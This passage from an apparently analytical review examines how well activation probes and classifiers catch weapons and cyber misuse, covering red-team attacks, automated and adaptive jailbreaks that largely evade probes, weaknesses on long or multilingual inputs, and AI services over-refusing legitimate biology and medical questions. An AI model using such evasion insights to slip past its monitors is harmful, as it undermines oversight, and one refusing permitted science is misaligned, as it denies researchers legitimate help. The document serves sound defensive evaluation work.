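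He and colleagues later ran several probes on the same six test sets and scored them by log-space AUROC. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention probe scored 98% on a set of 86 medical dialogues and 28% on the multilingual attacks. Scores vary so widely that a developer could not assume a good result on a new kind of text, though McKenzie and colleagues describe their probes' generalization as robust, and on average it may be. He and colleagues' own probe averaged 66.5% on these sets, compared with 74.0% for a fine-tuned classifier. They suggest that streaming probes do worse here because the conversations are short, at about 300 tokens, and the definition of harm is loose.

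### Seven thousand attacks on Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most relevant test for weapons content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get CBRN information. Unlike the 2025 study, this one included the model's replies. The exchanges came only from red-teamers who had contributed nothing to the training data. A red-teamer is likely to submit many variants of one idea, so a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets.

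Every monitor's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. An attack counted as successful if an automatic grader judged the reply harmful and the monitor did not flag it at any token. The probe using all layers held the attack success rate to about 1.4%. If that rate is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 attacks succeeded.

The baselines were two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model, and the other from an internal model about a third its size. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the Haiku one. This looks like a clear advance on the 2025 study, although the two studies used different models and attacks and can't be compared directly. The improved training objective probably explains part of the advance, since smoothing and softmax weights helped on these attacks.

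The true attack success rate may be somewhat higher than 1.4%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues graded the whole reply but counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came near the end, by which time a user could have read most of a harmful answer. They acknowledge that this may understate the rate. They also cut the recordings off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover longer inputs. Because they report each variation on the same 7,000 exchanges, the final settings may suit those exchanges slightly better than they suit new ones.

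The threshold is another limitation. WildChat is mostly ordinary chat, so a probe can flag less than 0.1% of it and still flag harmless scientific requests far more often. The probe flagged more of these requests than the external classifiers did.

### The same attacks on smaller open models

He and colleagues reused those 7,000 attacks to compare the older softmax-weighted loss with their own training objective, Top-K pooling with the variance penalty. They trained probes on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B). One biology test measured how well the probes distinguished the attacks from 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. A second used an in-house collection of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules.

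The chemistry test compared 895 attacks from Anthropic's earlier red teaming with harmless questions, most of them from science benchmarks and chemistry chats. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 without safety training wrote the synthetic chemistry training data. For each of many combinations of a rule, a type of person and a situation (such as an appeal to authority), it wrote one forbidden question and one legitimate question on a related subject, so that the topic alone would not reveal the label.

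The table gives the average log-space AUROC, in percent, for the older objective and for each change.

| Test and model | Softmax weights | Softmax weights and penalty | Top-K | Top-K and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3.1 | 65.35 | 68.99 | 78.83 | 82.15 |
| Biology, Qwen3 | 60.87 | 63.20 | 77.72 | 80.47 |
| Biology, Gemma 2 | 70.53 | 72.81 | 82.87 | 84.62 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3.1 | 78.93 | 79.30 | 80.96 | 81.68 |
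| Chemistry, Qwen3 | 73.45 | 74.37 | 75.52 | 76.22 |
| Chemistry, Gemma 2 | 76.41 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.14 |

Both changes help on every model in both domains. The improvement is 14 to 20 points on biology but under 3 points on chemistry. Llama's 2.75-point gain on chemistry is about the size of the standard deviation that He and colleagues report for the new probe, so it could be partly luck. In their main text, they report larger chemistry gains for two of the models, 4.0 points for Llama and 7.9 for Qwen3, but their tables don't support those numbers.

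The biology average combines very different scores from two test sets. He and colleagues report the older probe's score on the recorded attacks for Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and its score on the biology conversations can be calculated from that score and the average.

| Model and objective | Attacks against ordinary chat | Biology conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, softmax weights | 86.66 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3, Top-K and penalty | 94.07 | 66.88 |
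| Gemma 2, softmax weights | 94.18 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2, Top-K and penalty | 95.24 | 73.99 |

Most of the gain comes from the biology conversations. The older objective already performed well on the recorded attacks for Gemma 2, and the new one added about 1 point.

The likely reason is that recorded attacks are easy to tell apart from ordinary chat. Few WildChat users ask about pathogens or write anything resembling a jailbreak, so a probe could do well by recognizing the subject or the style. The crude mean probe's results support this explanation. On Gemma 2, it beat He and colleagues' probe at separating attacks from ordinary chat but scored only 26% on the biology conversations, where the dangerous and legitimate questions share a subject. The 1.4% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 also comes from comparing attacks with WildChat, so it shows that a probe can catch recorded attacks without bothering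 ordinary users. Telling a dangerous biology question from a legitimate one is harder, and even the best of these probes scored 74% on that task.

Some of the chemistry scores also rest on very little harmless text. Log-space AUROC starts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means 11 false alarms among the 11,000 WildChat conversations. Each of the seven harmless sets in the chemistry tests has fewer than 1,000 examples, so a rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms. The smallest set has 50 examples, so one false alarm is a rate of 2%. About two-thirds of the score on that set depends on one harmless example, the one the probe scores highest, yet the set counts for a seventh of the average. The averages are good enough to rank training methods evaluated on the same tests, but differences of a point or two between them mean little.

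### Probes and fine-tuned classifiers

He and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models to answer whether an exchange was harmful. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Retraining all the weights gave worse results. On Llama 3.1, the classifier has about 90 million additional weights, while the probe has 262,000 in total. The classifier also needs its own pass through the 8-billion-parameter model, so the difference in compute is larger than the difference in those weight counts.

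On biology with Llama, the probe and the classifier were practically level, at 82.15% and 82.40%. On chemistry, He and colleagues report 76.33% for the probe and 66.39% for the classifier. They don't say which model these figures refer to, and 76.33% matches none of the three averages in their tables, although it is close to the one for Qwen3. The probe probably did better on chemistry, but the 10-point margin is less certain.

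The probe tied with a classifier built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which is a better result than in the 2025 study, where probes only matched classifiers a few percent of the main model's size. But the classifier may be a weaker baseline, because He and colleagues trained it for one pass through the data and the probes for up to 10 or 20. A company that depended on an external classifier would presumably put more work into it, as Anthropic did with the Haiku classifier that slightly outperformed its probe.

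### How large the headline gains are

In summarizing their biology results, He et al. report that AUROC rises from 97.40% to 98.21%, log-space AUROC by "16.80%", and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by "35.55%".

The second figure is the difference in points between 65.35 and 82.15 on Llama, a relative increase of about 26%. The same change to the same probe raised AUROC by only 0.81 points.

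The third figure is ambiguous. He and colleagues write that the rate improves by 35.55% "relative to strong streaming baselines", which could mean 35.55 percentage points, say from 50% to about 86%, or a relative increase, say from 50% to about 68%. The log-space scores are consistent with both readings. On a logarithmic axis, 1% is halfway between 0.1% and 10%, and the true-positive rate can't fall as the threshold loosens, so a probe with a log-space AUROC of 82.15% must catch at least 64% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate, and a probe with 65.35% must catch at least 31%. Percentage points seem more likely, because He and colleagues report their other differences between scores that way. On either reading, the older probe missed more than a quarter of the harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate, since the newer one can't catch more than 100%.

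The same gap between AUROC and detection appears in much smaller models. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes for general harmful intent on 12 open models, using only 100 examples of each class. The average AUROC was 0.982, almost the same as He and colleagues report, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the probes missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts. If 200 examples are enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98, a score that high is weak evidence that a probe is ready for use.

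The language test by He and colleagues has the same problem. A probe trained only on English reached an AUROC of 99.66% on attacks in other languages, compared with 99.74% for one trained on a mixture of languages. The small difference is encouraging, but they report only AUROC for this test, which could hide a large loss of detection at low false-positive rates.

### Where the probe reads and how big the model is

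The part of the model that a probe reads can matter more than the training objective. In He and colleagues' chemistry tests, probes on the MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. The new objective gained less than 3 points on the same tests. A developer with a residual-stream probe for chemistry would therefore do better to move it to the MLP outputs before changing the training objective.

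The choice of activations matters less for biology. Attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 on Gemma 2. On Qwen3, the MLP outputs did best, 3.6 points ahead of the residual stream but only 0.6 ahead of the attention outputs.

He and colleagues chose attention outputs for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry "based on empirical performance", and they also show how K, the penalty and the moving average affect results on the test sets. If those results guided their choices, the final scores are slightly too high. This could explain a gap of 0.6 points, but probably not one of 10.

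Probes also work better on larger models. He and colleagues repeated the chemistry tests on three sizes of Qwen3, and log-space AUROC rose from 76.22% at 8 billion parameters to 78.99% at 14 billion and 80.48% at 32 billion. The older objective improved by a similar amount, from 73.45% to 77.02%, so the new objective kept its lead of about 3 points. Quadrupling the model's size helped the older probe slightly more than switching to the new objective did. This trend favors companies that guard much larger models, because the extra computation happens in the language model they already run and the probe stays tiny. But three sizes from one family are thin evidence that the trend continues at the scale of a leading commercial model.

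### What recorded attacks leave out

None of the attackers in these collections was trying to beat the probe under test. The red-teamers in the 2025 study attacked Claude 3.5 models behind external classifiers, while the probes read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could fare worse than external classifiers under direct attack. Similarly, He and colleagues describe their tests as "largely static" and expect that someone who knew about the probe could write text that kept the probe's score low.

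Recorded attacks may also make probes look better than they should in comparisons with external classifiers. Red-teamers keep working on whatever gets past the defence they face, and in Anthropic's earlier campaigns that defence was an external classifier. A newer external classifier trained on similar data probably misses some of the same attacks. A probe seems to make different mistakes, so attacks selected for beating classifiers would be easier for it to detect. If the attacks were collected against probes instead, the external classifier might well do better.

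Wang, Wei and colleagues give a more general reason for caution in *False Sense of Security*. Probes for malicious inputs did badly on text unlike their training data. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns instead of harmful meaning, and their controlled experiments supported this. A stored test set tends to share surface patterns with the training data, particularly if both come from similar red-teaming campaigns, whereas an attacker has an incentive to change those patterns and keep the meaning.

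An average over recorded attacks also can't show how the failures are distributed, which matters a great deal for universal jailbreaks. Suppose a monitor misses 1.4% of attacks at random. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one answer through, but practically no chance of getting eight answers in a row with one strategy. If the missed 1.4% instead all use the same strategy, the average is unchanged, but anyone who finds that strategy can use it on every question.

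## False alarms on legitimate science

Scientists who work with dangerous organisms and chemicals use the same words as someone planning an attack. Often the only difference is how the person intends to use the answer, which the text may not mention. A probe is therefore much more likely to flag harmless chemistry and biology than ordinary chat.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, give two examples from a set of biology tasks for AI agents. In one, the user wants to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. In the other, the user wants help producing an unnamed protein that can be identified as toxic only from the attached sequence file. A monitor that flagged alarming words would block the antivenom request and allow the request for the toxic protein.

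Tests on easy text understate this problem. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives results for several streaming probes on mathematics, programming exercises and general questions. A probe in the style of Constitutional Classifiers++ and a plain baseline probe each flagged 0.08% of the queries. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40% to 80% for simpler probes on harmless prompts containing threatening words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

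An overall false-positive rate can also hide frequent false alarms on legitimate science. Suppose a service has a million harmless exchanges, 10,000 of them from working scientists, and its monitor flags 5% of the scientific exchanges and 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.1%, which looks very good, but scientists get about half of the roughly 1,000 false alarms.

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged more harmless science than the external classifiers did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give no figures, so the difference could be slight or large.

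### The case against maximum-like scoring

He and colleagues attribute false alarms to scoring that gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring tokens, which lets a few sensitive terms decide the result. If this is the main cause, probes that weight all tokens equally should raise fewer false alarms on scientific text, and Top-K pooling should help most where sensitive terms are common.

To test for reliance on keywords, He and colleagues took about 64 terms, including names of pathogens and toxins, from the constitution behind Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. They paired each term with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections, translations and questions about word origins. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each pair, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how suspicious each prompt looked on a scale from 1 to 5. They kept the 448 prompts with the lowest rating.

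Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and the fine-tuned classifier's AUROC fell by a similar amount. The classifier doesn't take a maximum over token scores, so sensitive terms seem to mislead trained monitors more generally, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The new objective beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.53 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 points on Qwen3, but another probe beat both on each model.

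The test is also fairly easy. Filtering by Haiku's ratings removed about 320 of the 768 prompts, probably the hardest ones. He and colleagues report only AUROC, not the log-space score. They also didn't test the same prompts with the sensitive terms replaced, so part of the drop may come from the unusual requests themselves. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a crossword clue about a pathogen, and the training data may contain few such requests.

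### Everyday chemistry, random chat and exams

The chemistry tests allow a cleaner comparison, because two of the harmless sets come from WildChat. One contains 895 everyday chemistry questions. He and colleagues found them by searching for more than 80 chemistry terms, used Claude Sonnet to check that they were harmless, and then inspected them by hand. The other contains 974 random conversations about other subjects. Both tests use the same attacks, so any difference in a probe's score must come from the harmless text.

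The table gives log-space AUROC in percent.

| Model and objective | Everyday chemistry | Random chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, softmax weights | 63.88 | 83.72 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Top-K and penalty | 68.00 | 87.63 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3, softmax weights | 61.70 | 80.49 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3, Top-K and penalty | 69.92 | 86.84 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2, softmax weights | 72.44 | 88.68 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2, Top-K and penalty | 76.82 | 89.14 | 12.3 |

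Even with the new objective, the Llama probe catches about 20 percentage points fewer attacks, averaged over low false-positive rates, when the harmless inputs are chemistry questions instead of random chat.

The new objective improves results on everyday chemistry for all three models, but the gains only partly fit the diagnosis that the probes overreact to technical terms. On Gemma 2 it adds 4.4 points on chemistry and 0.5 on random chat, as expected if it mainly corrects that overreaction. On Llama it adds 4.1 points on chemistry and 3.9 on random chat, so most of the gain there seems unrelated to chemistry vocabulary.

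The mean probe's results are a bigger problem for the diagnosis that a few terms dominate the score. This probe weights every token equally, so a few terms can't dominate unless the text is very short. On Llama, it scored only 30.55% on everyday chemistry, the worst of the six probes, and 55.74% on random chat. Averaging also makes a probe miss attacks, which lowers both scores but can't explain the 25-point gap between them. The probe probably treats chemistry in general as a sign of harm, and averaging doesn't remove that signal when the whole conversation is about chemistry.

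The probes did much better on exam questions. He et al. tested the new Llama probe on 626 questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, covering high-school and college chemistry, college biology and college physics. It scored 99.87%, well above its score on random chat, so scientific vocabulary alone is evidently not enough to trigger it. The exam style may help, since textbook questions look little like requests to a chatbot. School science also rarely mentions weapons agents. But the same probe scored 81.19% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

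MMLU is therefore a poor substitute for working scientists' questions, and near-perfect scores on it raise the chemistry average. Some systems also refuse many exam questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Basic science made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. They tested the whole service, so we can't tell from the results whether a probe, another classifier or the model's own training caused the refusals.

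### Conversations where everyone is discussing biology

The probes' scores differ more on He and colleagues' in-house biology conversations, where harmful and harmless exchanges cover the same subject, than on any other weapons-related test. The table gives the scores on Gemma 2, the only model for which the published numbers cover all six designs. Two of the scores come from subtracting a known result from a published average.

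| How the probe combines evidence | Log-space AUROC, % |
|---|---|
| Top-K pooling with the variance penalty | 73.99 |
| Softmax-weighted average of token scores | 73.14 |
| Highest average in any short window | 49.2 |
| Softmax-weighted loss on smoothed scores | 46.9 |
| Attention-weighted average of token scores | 32.07 |
| Plain average of token scores | 26.12 |

The 27-point gap between Top-K pooling and the softmax-weighted loss is strong evidence that the training objective matters, because both probes used the same data and the same model's activations.

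It is less clear that the improvement comes from relying less on single terms. The softmax-weighted average also favors the highest-scoring tokens and has no smoothing against isolated spikes, yet it nearly tied with the new probe on Gemma 2. The Llama results fit this explanation much better. On Llama, the new probe scored 68.29%, the softmax-weighted average 53.53%, and the probe that takes the highest window 19.58%. The new probe still has a practical advantage on Gemma, because the softmax-weighted average in this comparison needs the complete text and so can't interrupt an answer.

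Log-space AUROC on this test falls whether the probe scores legitimate conversations too high or harmful ones too low, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean false alarms. He et al. don't separate the two kinds of error, and other researchers can't easily check which occurred because the collection is in-house.

### The novelist and the game player

He and colleagues also plotted token-by-token scores for eight harmless conversations. For each token, they calculated how many harmful exchanges the probe would miss if a developer raised the threshold to that token's score. The highest value in a conversation therefore shows how many harmful exchanges the probe would miss if the developer raised the threshold enough to let that conversation through.

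In one example, a novelist wants a name for a fictional disease and worries that the ideas so far sound too much like real ones. The softmax-weighted probe wrongly flags the request, but the new probe does not. The new probe also does better on four conversations about ordinary biology, including one on laboratory robots and one on growing and storing cells.

In another example, someone asks for advice on a computer game in which the player spreads a disease, and most of the probes flag the request as harmful. The difference from the novelist's request is probably how much of the text sounds dangerous. The novelist mentions a few disease names in a message that is otherwise about writing, while a question about strategy in a pandemic game may be entirely about spreading disease. Top-K pooling requires more evidence before raising an alarm, but the game question contains enough dangerous-sounding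 text to trigger one anyway.

The same thing can happen in a real laboratory discussion. He et al. say that their probe still performs worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, because a long discussion can produce consistently high scores that resemble those from malicious planning. They suggest combining the evidence from each passage with a model of the conversation's wider structure. They chose their eight examples to illustrate the errors, so the examples can't show how common each error is.

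### Data, objective or an unclear boundary

He and colleagues doubt that the training data is the main cause, and adding more data of the same kind didn't improve the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues themselves suggest creating synthetic examples aimed at the boundary they want a classifier to learn, and using data that looks more like real traffic.

Wang and colleagues found that probes trained without such examples misjudged most harmless prompts that were worded like malicious ones. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of malicious prompts with something innocent and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on malicious prompts and general instructions recognized only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. The probes had learned to treat a certain way of asking as suspicious,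 and when GPT-4o reworded a selection of these prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.

These probes read only the last token of a prompt, so maximum-like scoring can't explain their mistakes. Their training data had no harmless prompts phrased like malicious ones, which gave them little reason to learn more than superficial patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that learning such patterns is inherent to probing. They also found that the language models, when asked directly, could tell malicious from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the original data. This suggests that better-trained probes could extract more information from the activations, but Wang and colleagues don't report the result for the altered prompts. Their work covers harmful requests in general, without focusing on chemistry or biology.

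Data can't be the whole explanation either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the same collection of exchanges for their probe and their external classifiers, and the probe still flagged more legitimate science than the classifiers did. A linear probe may be too limited to represent a distinction as subtle as a person's purpose, even if the activations contain that information.

He and colleagues provide the best evidence on the objective, because they changed nothing else. They also confirmed that their method reduces the variance of the scores, as they intended. But extending the penalty to harmful exchanges lowered the variance further without improving detection, so lower variance is not a benefit in itself. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to replace the sensitive term in a harmless prompt with a neutral one and measure how far each probe's score falls.

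*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design, although it tested complete AI services. It used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one with an even higher risk classification. Even with human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Hazardous names can't explain that difference, so the services seem to have reacted to the task as well, refusing more often when the user wanted to make something.

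Weidener and colleagues count all of these refusals as mistakes. Others might want more caution about enzyme design than about structure prediction, and no technical measurement can settle that disagreement. Wintermute and colleagues write that the acceptable level of risk is "not fixed by nature" and argue that a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should follow different standards. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and the refusal rate on tasks adapted from published research ranged from 7% to 74%.

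Wintermute and colleagues also found that the combinations that refused more of this routine work refused more of the tasks with hidden hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this as a sign that the safeguards react to surface wording. A simpler explanation is that some companies are stricter than others about everything. Most of the combinations refused routine work at least as often as the hidden hazards, which is stronger evidence that the safeguards react to wording. But the hazards were in attached files, so a filter that reads only the request couldn't have found them.

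Dual-use ambiguity also affects individual judgments. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a biosecurity classifier raised three false alarms, all on proteins that have a medical or research use but come from a tick or from disease-causing bacteria. It attributes the classifier's missed hazards to the same ambiguity. The instructions for He and colleagues' own biology classifier permit medical, educational and defensive biology that gives no guidance for an attack, but forbid academic discussion that "still enables real-world biological harm". Careful experts could disagree about whether a particular protocol enables such harm.

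Alfano and colleagues leave such cases in computer security unlabelled. A language model does the labelling by working through a fixed set of policy questions. When an answer is uncertain, it follows both possibilities, and it assigns a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. This keeps arbitrary labels out of the training data but also removes the hardest cases from the test, so the probe's 93.1% detection rate doesn't cover them. A biology filter built this way could score very well and still be unpredictable for researchers whose normal work falls among the excluded cases.

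## Tests on long inputs, conversations and encoded text

Developers train most safety probes on short exchanges, usually in plain English. But users also paste in whole code repositories, talk for many turns and write in other languages, and attackers may encode their requests. The probe's weights and alarm threshold stay the same for all these inputs, so a probe that does well on text like its training data can fail when only the form of the text changes.

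### Google's tests on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. It covers only computer crime, and the probes monitor users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the model's replies. The error rates therefore don't apply to chemistry or biology, but the reasons some designs failed probably do.

The team trained its probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, and none was a long input. To make the long test inputs, the team surrounded a request with public code until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The attack conversations start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, while similar harmless ones discuss security throughout. The team created the known-jailbreak tests by applying published techniques to short attacks. For the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro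 rewrote each short attack, and an automatic grader checked that the new version still drew a harmful reply.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's alarm threshold on a separate collection of short prompts, by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The team chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they consider an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable. A company whose biology filter affects many working scientists might give more weight to false alarms on harmless biology questions.

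The table gives the main results in percent.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Attack conversations missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red teaming missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 19.67 |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 11.48 |
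| Standard attention probe | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.0 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 1.17 | 4.92 |
| Mean linear probe | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 13.55 | 75.41 |

The standard attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 87.88% in long ones. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. Both designs average over the whole input, so the surrounding text can outweigh the request. Attention weights help less as the prompt grows. If a harmful request has 100 tokens and the probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 5,000 tokens but only 10% in a prompt of 900,000.

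Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on longer texts, because each extra token is another chance for one. If each ordinary token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 5,000 tokens would set it off 0.5% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time. One of the team's MultiMax probes, which add up maximum scores, caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs. The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study also uses the highest score. It flagged 13.55% of harmless long inputs and three-quarters of harmless security conversations.

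The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages within short windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long inputs. An attention probe that also trained on long inputs did slightly better on both measures, but cost 22 times as much to train because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The team also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The final design trained only on short prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks, but the search had scored candidates partly on long prompts, so its result is a weaker test of transfer.

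The decimals make these differences look more precise than they are. Nearly all the percentages for long attacks correspond to whole numbers out of 231, with 7 misses for the selected probe, 11 for AlphaEvolve's and 203 for the standard attention probe. Chance could easily explain the gap between 7 and 11, but not the one between 7 and 203.

The ranking of designs also depends on whether the data seen in use differs from the training data. The standard attention probe was among the best designs on ordinary classification tasks, such as recognizing news topics, where the training and test data came from the same source. A developer who tested only on text similar to the training data would have had no reason to reject it.

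### Probes against a prompted language model

Kramár and colleagues report a weighted test error of 2.50% for one variant of their rolling-window probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't support their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models they tried. The selected probe's error is 2.64%, which is lower than the small Flash Lite model's 3.71% and close to the larger models' errors, at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost.

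The published weighted errors also don't match the stated weights. With weights of 50, 5 and 2, the nine error rates in the table give a weighted error of 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. The published figures fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. The nine error rates are unaffected, but the probe is further behind Flash when the stated weight is used.

Most of the remaining misses came from rewritten attacks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the automated red-teaming attacks, about twice the share that Flash missed. It also missed 8.58% of the plain short attacks, more than after the team had applied known jailbreaks to them. A jailbreak's strange wording may itself raise the probe's score, in which case a natural-sounding rewrite would remove a useful clue.

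The automated attacker was also fairly weak. An earlier version received feedback and could retry up to ten times, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt, so the team used a single attempt per attack. Stronger automated attacks can defeat a probe completely. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 produced by adaptive attacks.

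A stricter limit on false alarms makes the probe miss more attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, seven times the 0.1% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed on ordinary chat in their weapons tests. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth, the false-positive rate fell to 0.21%, but the probe then missed 9.96% of long attacks and 69.61% of automated red-teaming attacks. The selected probe's good result on long inputs therefore depends partly on a false-positive rate that would be too high for a weapons filter on a large public service.

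Conversations remained difficult for every monitor. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that escalated over several turns. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of them but flagged most harmless conversations about security. Even Flash flagged a fifth of the harmless conversations, although these false-positive rates appear to come from only 61 conversations.

Dilution and repeated chances for error don't depend on a text's subject, so both problems should apply equally to a long document about microbiology. The recorded attacks in the weapons tests were much shorter, so we don't know how often a weapons probe would fail on such a document. The chemistry probes from He and colleagues were trained on single questions, so their results provide little evidence about a chemistry conversation that becomes dangerous only after several turns. The softmax-weighted and Top-K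 training objectives might reduce the false alarms that the older moving-average probe raised, but neither has a published test on inputs near a million tokens.

### Sending uncertain cases to Flash

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with Flash in a two-threshold cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and Flash decides the rest. Unlike a cascade that sends everything suspicious to the second stage, this one lets the probe flag very high-scoring prompts without Flash.

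The best cascade setting had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. This can happen because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, and the cascade uses Flash only where the probe is unsure. However, most settings have overlapping error bars, so the improvement over Flash is uncertain, while the saving in cost is much clearer.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues report in their main text that the best setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash, but in an appendix they give a figure of about 3%. They also say that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the cascade would then send about 2% of prompts to Flash, unless the prompts the probe is uncertain about are shorter than average. At any of these rates, the cascade avoids more than 90% of the calls to Flash.

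The same approach should work for chemistry and biology if the second model makes different mistakes from the probe. But the cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because it never sends that prompt to Flash. The probe's high miss rate on rewritten attacks therefore affects the cascade too.

### From English to other languages

A biology probe that He and colleagues trained on English lost only 0.22 points of AUROC when they tested it on other languages. It did almost as well on those languages as a probe trained on the same number of exchanges in a mixture of languages. The probe therefore seems to have learned something independent of language, but the harmless examples were ordinary chat, which makes the test easy in any language.

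Harder test examples can reverse the conclusion. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes for general harmfulness on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The harmless prompts were unrelated instructions in the easy test and resembled harmful requests in the hard test. The table gives AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
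|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe transferred well to widely used languages in both tests, but in Amharic it did little better than chance on the hard test. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. Poor translation doesn't fully explain the weaker results in some languages. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality, yet performance dropped by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

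Balani and Panda dispute the conclusion of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages. According to them, the study found that models still represent harmfulness well in languages with little training data, although they refuse far fewer harmful requests in those languages. The study used easy harmless prompts, which Balani and Panda argue can't show whether the representation is intact. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but their own comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the harmless prompts, because the two tests also use different harmful prompts and read different layers of the model.

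Training a probe on more languages may not solve the problem. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes retraining a harm probe on ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each. On a multilingual test, AUROC improved for only one of four model families, and the average fell by 0.006. If the model itself represents a language poorly, more probe training can't supply the missing information.

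The result from He and colleagues probably holds for separating biology attacks from ordinary chat in major languages. A filter that serves scientists worldwide also has to recognize a legitimate biology question in Swahili or Telugu, and there is no comparable test of that.

### Text the model has learned to decode

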